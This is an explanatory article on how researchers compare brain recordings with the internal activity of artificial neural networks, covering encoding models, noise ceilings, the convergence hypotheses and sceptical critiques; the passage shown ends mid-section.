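# Representational similarity between brains and artificial neural networks

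## How brain activity and network activity are compared

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until their outputs are good. Since about 2014, neuroscientists have found that the internal activity of such networks partly predicts brain activity. When a person and an image-recognition network receive the same photographs, a simple statistical model can use the network's activity to estimate the person's brain responses, including responses to photographs not used to fit the model. Similar results exist for networks that predict words and networks that process sound. Engineers trained most of these networks only on their tasks, without brain data, so the match needs an explanation.

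In this field, a representation is the pattern of activity in neurons or network units that carries information about an input. Brain similarity is how closely a network's representations match recorded brain activity on a stated measure. Many papers call it "brain alignment", which is unrelated to whether an AI system shares human goals.

### Layers, units and embeddings

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the output of earlier layers. The list of activations that a layer produces for one input is that layer's embedding of the input. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compared the human brain with the largest version of Meta's image network DINOv3, which has 40 layers.

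Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces an embedding for every token. In *TRIBE*, a study of people watching television and films, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each spoken word together with the 1,024 words before it, so the same word has a different embedding in a different conversation. They then averaged the embeddings of the word's tokens to get a single embedding of 2,048 numbers per word at each layer. For the video, they averaged over all the patches of the picture to keep the data manageable. This discarded information about where things were in the picture, so they expected worse predictions in the early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field. Researchers make such choices before they compare embeddings with brain data, and the choices affect the score.

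### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where neurons have been active. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, about 100,000 in a typical scan (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. Its spatial resolution is roughly a centimetre, compared with roughly a millimetre for fMRI with a strong 7-tesla magnet (*Brain decoding*, 2023). Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp with similar precision in time.

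Electrocorticography (ECoG) is both fast and local, because surgeons lay a grid of electrodes directly on the brain. Only patients who need the operation for medical reasons can take part, and each electrode still sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, according to *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025). To record close to the level of single neurons, researchers mostly implant electrodes in the cortex of macaque monkeys.

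fMRI measures blood flow, which lags well behind the activity of neurons. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025), EEG recordings carried the most information about an image 110 milliseconds after it appeared, MEG recordings after 380 milliseconds, and fMRI recordings after about 4.5 to 5.2 seconds. This slowness is a serious handicap for studying speech. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari (2026) describe an fMRI dataset in *BBScore*, a Stanford lecture on comparing models with brains. People heard 78,893 words of stories in about 370 minutes, with one scan every two seconds, or about seven words per scan.

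Most of the evidence comes from three regions. The ventral stream, which supports object recognition, runs forward from area V1 at the very back of the brain, through V2 and V4 along the underside, to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Auditory cortex lies on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, near the ear and mostly hidden in a deep fold. The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people, that respond to both spoken and written language. The maps of d'Ascoli and colleagues broadly follow this layout. Video features gave the best predictions at the back of the brain, audio features near the upper temporal lobe, and text features in large parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex.

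### The encoding model

The standard comparison starts by presenting the same stimuli to a brain and to a network. The researcher then takes the activity of one layer and arranges it as a table X, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. A second table, Y, holds the brain responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each voxel or electrode. An encoding model is a regression that predicts Y from X, and the usual choice is ridge regression. It finds the table of weights W that minimises

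‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The left-hand term is the squared error of the predictions. The right-hand term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the problem often has no single answer. For example, if a layer has 2,048 units and the experiment has 1,000 images, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce the training responses perfectly, including their noise. Researchers choose λ by testing values on data left out of the fit. Raugel and colleagues tried ten values between 1 and 100 million.

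With fMRI, the regression also has to account for the delay in the blood response. Dupré la Tour and colleagues entered each feature several times at different delays and fitted the weights for these copies separately for every voxel. Raugel and colleagues, who worked with still images, used the signal 5.5 seconds after each image appeared.

The researcher then applies the fitted weights to the layer's activity for new stimuli to predict the brain's responses. For each voxel or electrode, the score is the Pearson correlation r between predicted and recorded responses. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation ignores scale and offset, so a model that predicts every rise and fall at half its true size still scores 1. The researcher repeats the procedure for other layers, networks and brain areas. Raw scores are usually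 modest. In the fMRI data of Raugel and colleagues, the fully trained network averaged 0.09 across voxels and reached 0.45 in the best one.

Researchers deliberately restrict the mapping to be linear because a linear regression can only reweight and add up the features a layer already provides. A more flexible mapping could compute new features, which would then be attributed to the network. The restriction reduces accuracy. d'Ascoli and colleagues, who consider the linear assumption probably wrong, trained a second network to map the embeddings onto the brain, and their average score fell from 0.31 to 0.23 when they removed that network.

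Encoding models are one of several families of measures. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between each system's responses to different stimuli, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the systems' main directions of variation. Public platforms such as Brain-Score rank networks on shared datasets.

### The noise ceiling

A brain does not respond identically to the same picture twice. Part of this variation comes from the scanner or electrode, part from the brain itself, and no model that knows only the stimulus can predict it. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on a given set of recordings. Experimenters estimate it by repeating some of the stimuli. One macaque dataset in the Stanford lecture has 100 test images that each monkey saw 30 times.

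Suppose that the average response to each stimulus is a reproducible signal plus some leftover noise. Reliability is the share of the variance that belongs to the signal:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

To estimate the reliability of the average response across repetitions, researchers split the repetitions into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two averages across stimuli. Each half is noisier than the full set because it contains fewer repetitions. The standard Spearman–Brown correction accounts for this by estimating the reliability of the full average as 2h/(1 + h), where h is the correlation between the halves. For example, a correlation of 0.54 gives a reliability of 0.70.

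*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives that the highest possible correlation between a model and a recording is the square root of the recording's reliability. A perfect model would output the signal exactly, so only the noise in the recording would lower the correlation. When two recordings are correlated with each other, the noise in both lowers the correlation. A perfect model can therefore correlate more strongly with a recording than a second recording does.

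If a model has a raw correlation of 0.42 with responses whose reliability is 0.70, the ceiling is √0.70, or about 0.84, and the corrected correlation is 0.42/0.84 = 0.50. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model captures about 25% of the explainable variance. Working in variances from the start gives the same result, since 0.42² is 0.176 and 0.176/0.70 is about 0.25. A model would need a corrected correlation of about 0.71 to explain half of the explainable variance.

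One common mistake is to divide by the reliability instead of its square root, which would turn 0.42 into 0.60 and make models look closer to the limit than they are. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (2025), van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart surveyed the literature and found this to be the most common interpretation of split-half ceilings. Another mistake is to report a correlation as a share of variance without squaring it. D'Ascoli and colleagues describe a corrected correlation of 0.54 as 54% of the explainable variance, but the squared figure is about 30%. The meaning of "normalized" also needs checking in each paper. Raugel and colleagues use it for a score divided by its own maximum, which reaches 1 by construction and involves no noise ceiling.

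The noise ceiling is an estimate, and often too low. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, worked out what the common methods converge to and checked the results on simulated and real recordings. The main methods for averaged responses are nearly accurate when the repetitions come from one person under constant conditions, but they underestimate the ceiling when the repetitions come from different people, whose brains express the same signal differently. A procedure common in language studies, which predicts a person's responses from those of other people and extrapolates to an unlimited number of them, also tends to underestimate the ceiling. This may explain why published models so often score above it. Where only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the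 corrected one, which would be 0.42 to 0.50 in the worked example.

A ceiling is also a property of the dataset rather than the brain area. In the example, doubling the number of repetitions would raise the reliability from 0.70 to 0.82, and it would also raise the raw score of an unchanged model. "Signal" includes anything that the stimulus reliably causes. If a film scene quickens every viewer's pulse and this affects the scan, the effect counts as explainable.

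### Why test stimuli must be independent

A regression with thousands of weights can overfit its training data, so only its predictions for held-out stimuli count as evidence. Even these predictions are a weak test if the held-out stimuli closely resemble the training stimuli, as they usually do in continuous material. Neighbouring moments of a story share a topic and a speaker, the blood response to one moment overlaps with the response to the next, and scanner signals drift slowly. If a researcher shuffles the time points before splitting them into training and test sets, nearly every test point has close neighbours in the training set, and a model can score well because of these similarities alone.

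*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) compared shuffled splits with splits that kept blocks of text unbroken, using a dataset of short passages that several earlier studies had shuffled. With shuffled splits, a control model with no linguistic content, which encoded only that sentences close together in a passage resemble each other, predicted the brain responses better than OpenAI's language model GPT2-XL. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with unbroken blocks. In one of the two experiments, the layer scores from the two kinds of split had a correlation of −0.93.

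The remedy is to test on unbroken blocks and discard the data at their edges. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, offers this as a standard option. Maier and colleagues add that the discarded gap should be longer than the time over which signal and noise stay correlated. They also recommend filtering the training and test data separately, because filtering spreads information across time.

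Even when training and test material don't overlap, they can be more or less similar. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained a model mostly on six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*. It scored 0.32 on a seventh season and 0.21 on a mixture of other films, including cartoons and a wildlife documentary.

### The untrained baseline

Even a network with random weights can score above zero. Its layers transform the input in thousands of different ways, some of which preserve features that the brain also responds to, such as local contrast, and the regression picks out the useful ones. Researchers therefore usually use the score of the same architecture untrained, rather than zero, as the baseline, and attribute the difference between the two scores to training.

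The difference between trained and untrained networks varies widely across studies. In the fMRI data of Raugel and colleagues, the average correlation tripled from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. *Reason to Play* (2026) used Qwen 3.5 language models to predict the brain activity of people playing video games, and the trained models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times as high as untrained copies.

In V1, trained and untrained networks can score about equally well. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared small image networks with human fMRI using RSA. On images at the resolution used in training, the trained and untrained networks scored almost the same (0.046 and 0.045), although the trained one classified 75% of its test images correctly and the untrained one only 10%, which is chance level. On enlarged images, the untrained network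 scored higher. That lead is probably fragile, because *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) found that the ranking depends on how researchers normalise the networks' activity. The networks are small and the scores very low, but these results are reason enough to ask for the untrained network's score whenever a paper attributes a match to training.

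### What a high score means

A network may predict held-out responses close to a well-estimated ceiling and far better than its untrained copy does. From a successful prediction, Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude only that some of the information in the network's features is also present in the part of the brain that produced the responses. Many researchers want to conclude more, for instance that the two systems organise the information in the same way, or that they arrive at it by the same computation. Researchers disagree about whether a high score can justify either of those conclusions.

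## The view that hard tasks force brains and networks into similar representations

The convergence view holds that brains and networks have similar representations because they solve the same hard tasks. Recognising an object from any angle and in any light is hard, and on this view there are only a few good ways to do it. Evolution and learning led the primate brain to one of them, and engineers arrived at a similar one by trying to make image recognition accurate, mostly with no interest in neurons. A high brain-similarity score would then reflect constraints that shaped both systems, which would be a reason to expect the two to organise information alike.

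### Goal-driven modelling

The argument grew out of goal-driven modelling. In this method, a researcher trains a network solely on a task that matters to an animal, freezes the network's weights, and then compares its activity with brain recordings. In the standard case, the network learns to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories. The late layers of such networks predict responses in IT, the middle layers predict V4 and the early layers predict V1, although the training data contain nothing about neurons. Cao and Yamins (2021) stress how surprising this is in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*.

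Cao and Yamins use control experiments to answer the objection that a regression on thousands of features will fit almost anything. Untrained networks, shallower networks, layers paired with the wrong brain area and even neurons from other brain areas all gave significantly worse predictions. An "ideal observer", a model given each object's category and other attributes directly, solves the task perfectly but predicts IT far less well than a network that starts from pixels. The control with untrained networks is less convincing in V1, where some later comparisons found little difference between trained and untrained networks.

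Cao and Yamins then borrow the "no-miracles" argument from the philosophy of science: a theory's success at predicting something very hard to predict would be a miracle unless the theory had captured something real. Their example is the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick's model implied a particular pattern of spots on an X-ray photograph, and a molecule with a very different structure would have been unlikely to produce it. Cao and Yamins hold that the responses of monkey neurons to new images are similarly hard to predict by luck. They accept that the argument fails if the prediction problem is easy, and their critics disagree with them about how hard it is.

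### The contravariance principle

The underlying idea is that the harder a task is, the smaller the set of systems that can perform it. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. A network that only has to tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background could measure their areas, count their corners or check a few well-chosen pixels. None of these shortcuts would work for 1,000 kinds of object in real photographs, so the networks that succeed at that task can differ less from one another.

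Cao and Yamins describe the principle as a tautology. The part about the number of solutions is true by definition, because they define a harder task as one whose solutions are a subset of the solutions to an easier task. But the definition alone does not show that the remaining solutions resemble each other, since even a small set can contain two solutions with little in common. Cao and Yamins treat the strength of the constraint as an empirical question and point to fins, which evolved separately in several lineages and are alike in the ways that matter for swimming.

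The principle's proponents acknowledge that it has limits. It explains a feature of the brain only if the demands of a task shaped that feature, and some features may instead result from limits on development or energy use, or from historical accident. Network size also matters because a simple task can still constrain a small network. The method should work best when the network is only just large enough for its task. The practical advice for experimenters is to start with difficult, natural tasks. The common practice is to study the simplest version of a problem first, but a simple task may have many unrelated solutions.

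### Weak and strong alignment

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems about pairs of networks with similar architectures. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinearity, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Two networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant converts A's values of z into B's for every input, without losing information:

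z_B = T z_A + a

Weak alignment allows B's units to be arbitrary mixtures of A's, and an encoding model looks for this kind of relation between a network and a brain. Strong alignment is stricter, requiring each unit in A to have its own counterpart in B with the same values, apart from a change of scale.

The first theorem states that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided the task uses the units there. Suppose, for example, that A has two units with values z₁ and z₂, and that B's two units have the values z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The layers are weakly aligned because either pair can be calculated from the other. After the ReLU, however, A's responses have a bend wherever z₁ or z₂ passes through zero, while B's have one wherever z₁ + z₂ or z₁ − z₂ does. A linear map can stretch or rotate the responses but cannot move a bend to a different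 set of inputs, so the next layers of A and B cannot be weakly aligned. In general, weak alignment at the next layer requires the bends to coincide, which happens only if the individual units correspond.

A unit counts as used if its z crosses zero for some of the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output some weight. Let m be the smallest number of used units, or "used axes", with which a network of this architecture can solve the task to a given accuracy. Yamins and Nayebi take m as their measure of how hard the task is for that layer. If the layer has d units in network A, and AxisAlign is the fraction of them with an exact counterpart in B, then

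AxisAlign ≥ m/d

Suppose a layer has 100 units and a task needs at least 80 of them. Every unit that a network uses for the task has a counterpart in any other network that solves it, so at least 80% of the axes match. If the layer had 1,000 units and the task still needed only 80, only 8% of the axes would be guaranteed to match.

### Zippering

The first theorem assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers. A second derives it from weak alignment at the last layer, which two networks have if their outputs are identical. This theorem requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates what other units do. The last layer's values can then almost always be built from the previous layer's units in only one way, apart from the order and scale of those units. The two networks must therefore match unit by unit at that previous layer, and the same reasoning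 applies to the layer before it. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering", a name that comes from an earlier experiment with image networks trained from different random starting weights. Those networks were close to linearly equivalent before each nonlinearity, moved apart after it, and came back together at the next layer.

Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version:

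AxisAlign ≥ 1 − e²(L₁L₂…)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched, and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back. If L were 2 at each of five layers, this growth would make the error term 1,024 times as large. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated these constants for any standard architecture, so the formula does not give a percentage for a real pair of networks.

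In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the unit-by-unit result covers two kinds of component inside each layer but not the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. The theory predicts only weak alignment in the residual stream, so a search for matching units there could miss matches that exist elsewhere in the network.

### Do the assumptions hold?

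Large networks have many more weights than they seem to need, which appears to violate minimality. Yamins and Nayebi reply that m should be compared with the width of a layer, d, and not with the number of weights. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in practice, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added units are useful. This is an informed guess, and to measure m, researchers would have to narrow or prune layers until performance drops. There is also evidence of redundancy. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) cites findings that deep networks contain blocks of similar layers, and that removing layers from these blocks has very little effect on performance.

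The assumption of near-linear equivalence is realistic for two copies of one architecture trained on the same images, but much less so for a network and a brain. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, estimates that networks explain about half the variance in high-level visual neurons, which leaves errors far larger than the approximate theorems allow. Another mismatch is that the theorems concern a unit's summed input before the nonlinearity, whereas electrodes record a neuron's spikes, which are its output.

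No one knows whether real brains use minimal circuits, though Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours them because they save energy. Monkeys and networks also do not have quite the same task, since monkeys did not evolve to sort photographs into 1,000 labelled categories. Cao and Yamins expect the match between brains and networks to weaken as their tasks and resources diverge.

Yamins and Nayebi cite a study of recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. Harder tasks made the activity patterns of separately trained networks more alike, even as their weights grew more different. Yamins and Nayebi call convergence between brains and networks "probably inevitable", but that conclusion depends on the theorems' conditions holding in brains, which nobody has checked.

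### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Contravariance concerns systems that solve the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured more broadly that networks trained on different tasks, and even different kinds of data, develop more similar representations as they improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In their analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either gradually recover the statistics of the world that produced both.

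"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three arguments that networks converge on similar representations. First, each additional task or piece of data rules out some representations, so fewer are left for general-purpose networks, much as in the contravariance principle. Second, a larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions even when they could fit their data in many complicated ways, and this tendency strengthens as they grow. The second argument assumes that different kinds of training have roughly the same best representation, which is close to the hypothesis itself.

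Huh and colleagues also prove a result for an idealised world made of separate events, in which every event corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text. They consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. After ideal training, the similarity between the embeddings of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Because of the one-to-one correspondence, these probabilities are the same for images and texts, and so are the similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The authors acknowledge this limit, and their own data fit it, since more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models.

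Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images, and for its caption, they used a language model to find the ten most similar captions. The score is the average share of these ten neighbours that the two models have in common, at the best-matching pair of layers. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 at any one pair of layers, so the agreement is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

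Their discussion of brains is short and relies on earlier studies. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) examined the link more directly in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 fMRI studies. They asked whether the factors that should drive convergence also make language models more similar to the brain. They conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis, but the individual results conflict. One study found that training on many kinds of instruction raised brain similarity by 6% on average, while another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

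### What converges

If two spaces have the same geometry, we should be able to match their points without being told which ones correspond. For example, "dog" might lie near "wolf" and far from "teapot" in both a text space and an image space. With enough such relations, the distances alone identify the matching points. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence could make this possible. Mineault reports that researchers have since aligned the text and image spaces of separately trained networks without any paired examples, which is good evidence that the spaces share structure.

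The most influential objection is about measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they learn. First, measures such as CKA give even unrelated representations a score above zero, and this score rises with the number of units relative to the number of test inputs. Second, deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score expected by chance. To correct for both, researchers can shuffle which caption belongs to which image, repeat the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers, and count only similarity that exceeds the shuffled scores.

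Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA scores correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Better models were more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic original. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further, arguing that the Platonic hypothesis risks treating spurious correlations as genuine representation and needs an account of how networks use their representations in tasks.

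Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the global trend can disappear because of how the correction handles a maximum over layers, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in more than scale, because some compare distances and others compare only which items are neighbours.

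*THE PLATONIC UNIVERSE* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem with the maximum by using one chosen layer per network instead of searching for the best-matching pair of layers. It compares eleven families of networks on telescope images of galaxies and on spectra, which record a galaxy's light by wavelength. Networks whose embeddings carried more information about a galaxy's mass, redshift and star formation also had more galaxy neighbours in common, even between images and spectra. CKA showed no such relation. Together with the results of Gröger and colleagues, this makes shared neighbourhoods the best-supported form of convergence so far.

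Similar representations can still come from different processing. Mahaut and Baroni compared four image networks layer by layer and found that layers at similar depths generally matched best. But the networks trained to classify objects lost much of their information about colour and texture in the last layers, while DINOv2, which learns without labels, kept it. A network trained to predict the next pixel grouped images by meaning in its middle layers and lost that grouping in later layers. The training task clearly affects how a network processes images, which fits contravariance better than the idea that all capable networks end up with the same representation.

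### Convergence as the default

Mineault argued in a November 2026 debate in the *Journal of Neuroscience* that researchers should treat convergence as the default and study where capable networks and brains diverge. The Platonic hypothesis does not hold exactly for the brain. If it did, neuroscientists could simply wait for better AI models. The differences between networks and brains may reveal constraints particular to brains, and perhaps why brains are so robust.

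His list of gaps includes these:

- **The predictive gap.** About half of the variance in high-level visual neurons remains unexplained. Scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years, and Mineault sees no sign that larger and more diverse datasets will raise them.
- **The geometry gap.** Brain activity predicts network units less well than the units predict brain activity, which suggests that networks have dimensions the brain lacks. Brains and networks may still share a small core of high-variance dimensions. The extra ones each carry little variance, so many similarity measures barely register them.

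Mineault also thinks that brains and networks balance the capacity and robustness of the visual code differently. In the visual cortex of mice, the variance along the Nth-largest dimension of activity falls roughly as 1/N. If it fell faster, the code could carry less information, and if it fell more slowly, tiny changes to an image could cause abrupt changes in the response.

The stalled scores are a serious problem for the convergence view, which predicts that networks should keep becoming more similar to the brain as they get better at the task. Its defenders can answer that labelling photographs has stopped being a good stand-in for what vision evolved to do. That answer is testable because, if it is right, networks trained on more natural tasks should match the brain more closely.

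## The view that predicting brain activity is weak evidence of shared computation

Sceptics think that even a network whose predictions reached the noise ceiling might work quite differently from the brain. They argue that different mechanisms can carry out the same function, so two systems can respond alike but work differently. They also argue that a regression can use any network feature that correlates with whatever the neurons respond to, and many features of natural images and speech are correlated. If both claims are true, networks that compute as the brain does and networks that don't will often get similar scores, so a high score is weak evidence of shared computation. The argument leaves open whether brains and networks do share computations.

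### The logical argument

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, took statements from published papers and rewrote them as formal arguments. A common pattern was:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do.
- The model correlates with these data.
- Therefore, the model does what humans do.

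If P stands for "correlates with the data" and Q for "does what humans do", this argument is modus ponens: from P → Q and P, infer Q. The form is valid, so any fault must lie in the premises. Guest and Martin doubt that anyone really believes P → Q, because researchers don't apply the modus tollens that it also permits: from P → Q and not-Q, infer not-P. For example, adversarial images contain changes that people can't see but that make a network call a panda a gibbon. The network plainly does not do what humans do, so by modus tollens it should not correlate with human data. Instead of drawing that conclusion, researchers say that the network needs better training or a different design.

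Guest and Martin hold that the true conditional is instead Q → P, meaning that a model that does what humans do will correlate with human data. But inferring Q from Q → P and P is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a street may also be wet because someone washed it. Q → P does imply that a model that fails to correlate with the data does not do what humans do.

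The inference fails because of multiple realizability, the principle that different mechanisms can perform the same function. Guest and Martin imagine two clocks that look identical and show the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. The clockwork one needs winding, but it would be a mistake to infer that the digital one does too because it also shows the time. Whether an analogy is safe depends on facts about the things compared. The melting point of one sample of a chemical element holds for every other sample, but the melting point of one piece of wax may not hold for another, because waxes differ in composition. Neuroscientists don't yet know the brain's mechanisms well enough to tell whether comparing brains and networks is like comparing samples of an element or pieces of wax.

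The clocks match only on the outside, whereas an encoding model compares two systems' internal signals. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which adopts Guest and Martin's reasoning, notes that multiple realizability is usually detected using information about internal mechanisms. But a regression between internal signals provides only weak information about those mechanisms. The digital clock's internal counter would predict the position of a gear in the clockwork one, because both track the time. Two visual systems that track the same objects can also have correlated internal signals, whatever their mechanisms.

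Brains and networks are still worth comparing if multiple realizability is true. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the principle gives psychologists no reason to dismiss neuroscience or network models.

### How much a high score should count

Guest and Martin's argument shows that a high score does not prove shared computation, but scientific evidence rarely provides that kind of proof. Scientists gain confidence in a theory when its predictions come true, even though another theory might have made the same predictions. Cao and Yamins's no-miracles argument is of this kind, an inference to the best available explanation. Guest and Martin acknowledge that such inferences share the logical form of affirming the consequent. They reply that inference to the best explanation needs good explanations to choose from, which the field may not have yet,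 and that using probabilities cannot fix an argument whose premises are never true.

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a high score is worth. Let S be the hypothesis that a network shares the brain's computation, and R the hypothesis that it uses some rival mechanism. After a high score,

P(S | high) / P(R | high) = [P(S) / P(R)] × [P(high | S) / P(high | R)]

Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% probability for S and believes that a network sharing the brain's computation would score high on either of two tests 90% of the time. If rival mechanisms would score high on the first test only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a high score raises the probability of S to 69%. If they would score high on the second test 75% of the time, the ratio is 1.2, and a high score raises the probability only to 23%. About twelve independent high scores on the second test would equal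 one on the first. A low score on the second test would change the probability more than a high one, cutting it from 20% to 9%.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute is over P(high | R), which researchers can investigate. Cao and Yamins describe control experiments that lower the estimate, because untrained and shallower networks predicted IT significantly worse. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues raise it in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), citing evidence that networks with very different architectures predict brain responses about equally well and that untrained ones often do fairly well. They add that Brain-Score's five IT benchmarks used three monkeys and two very similar sets of images, so successes on them are far from independent.

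The most serious alternative to shared computation is that a trained network recognises objects by different features from those the brain uses. Bowers and colleagues give reasons to think that such a network could still predict brain activity well.

### What natural images leave uncontrolled

Bowers and colleagues distinguish prediction-based experiments from controlled ones. Prediction-based experiments use images that differ in many ways at once and give the model a single score averaged over all of them. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one feature at a time to test a hypothesis about its effect. Both kinds of experiment can use the same data. For example, one of the monkey datasets in Brain-Score systematically varies the size, position and orientation of objects, but Brain-Score averages over these differences.

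Bowers and colleagues' main example is shape and texture, which are correlated in photographs, since things shaped like cats usually have fur. People recognise objects mostly by shape, while many image networks rely more on texture. When experimenters put the texture of elephant skin on a picture of a cat, people still saw a cat, but a standard network classified the picture as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues argue that the texture features of such a network may still predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape.

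In a simplified case, a neuron responds only to a shape feature, a network unit responds only to a texture feature, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8 across photographs. The unit then predicts the neuron's response with a correlation of 0.8, although it carries no separate information about shape. Testing on held-out photographs does not reveal the problem, because the two features are correlated there too. The correlation between the unit and the neuron falls to zero on images that combine shapes and textures at random.

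Bowers and colleagues also describe a network that learned to classify photographs by a small patch of pixels whose position indicated the category. Its RSA score against monkey IT depended on where the experimenters put the patches. When the distances between patches mirrored the distances between IT's responses to the categories, the score came close to that of a network pretrained on natural photographs. The experimenters chose these positions deliberately, so the result shows that a network can score well for the wrong reason, but not that ordinary networks do. Other properties could also inflate scores, such as the number of dimensions in a network's activity or, in language studies, word frequency.

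Bowers and colleagues also doubt goal-driven modelling's premise that the visual system evolved to classify objects. Evolution modifies existing structures under many pressures, which is why humans have an injury-prone spine adapted from that of four-legged animals. In one simulation, virtual robots selected only for behaving differently from one another ended up walking further than robots selected for walking. If vision has a similarly indirect history, a network optimised for classification alone may arrive at a different solution from the brain's.

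### The case for controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues want researchers to judge models by severe tests, meaning experiments that a model would probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way. In the Bayesian example, such a test is one with a low P(high | R). They review a long list of psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce, including these:

- **Overall shape.** Networks recognised silhouettes better when experimenters rearranged the parts than when they made the outline jagged. People show the opposite pattern.
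- **Relations between parts.** People rarely confuse two objects if a part has moved from above its neighbour to below it. Networks did confuse them, even after training on such relations.
- **Uncrowding.** Drawing a square around two short lines makes it harder to judge whether they line up, but adding more squares makes it easier again. Standard networks don't show this effect.
- **Same or different.** Networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same often failed on new kinds of shape.
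- **Random images.** Networks can learn arbitrary labels for about a million images that look like television static.

Critics quoted in Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) blame the shortage of severe tests on peer review, which they think rewards researchers for highlighting similarities and minimising differences.

Most of these findings concern behaviour. A network could represent images much as IT does and still use those representations differently to produce an answer. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that networks are complete models of human vision than against the claim that one layer matches one brain area.

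### What explanation would need

In *From Prediction to Understanding*, an essay later published in *Neuron*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) extend the sceptical case to foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. One example is Centaur, a model of human decisions in hundreds of psychology experiments. It predicts new participants' choices better than classical cognitive models do, and training on human choices made its internal activity more similar to fMRI recordings. But critics found that it sometimes predicts choices accurately from patterns in the sequence of choices, without any information about the task. Serre and Pavlick consider that strategy incompatible with how people decide.

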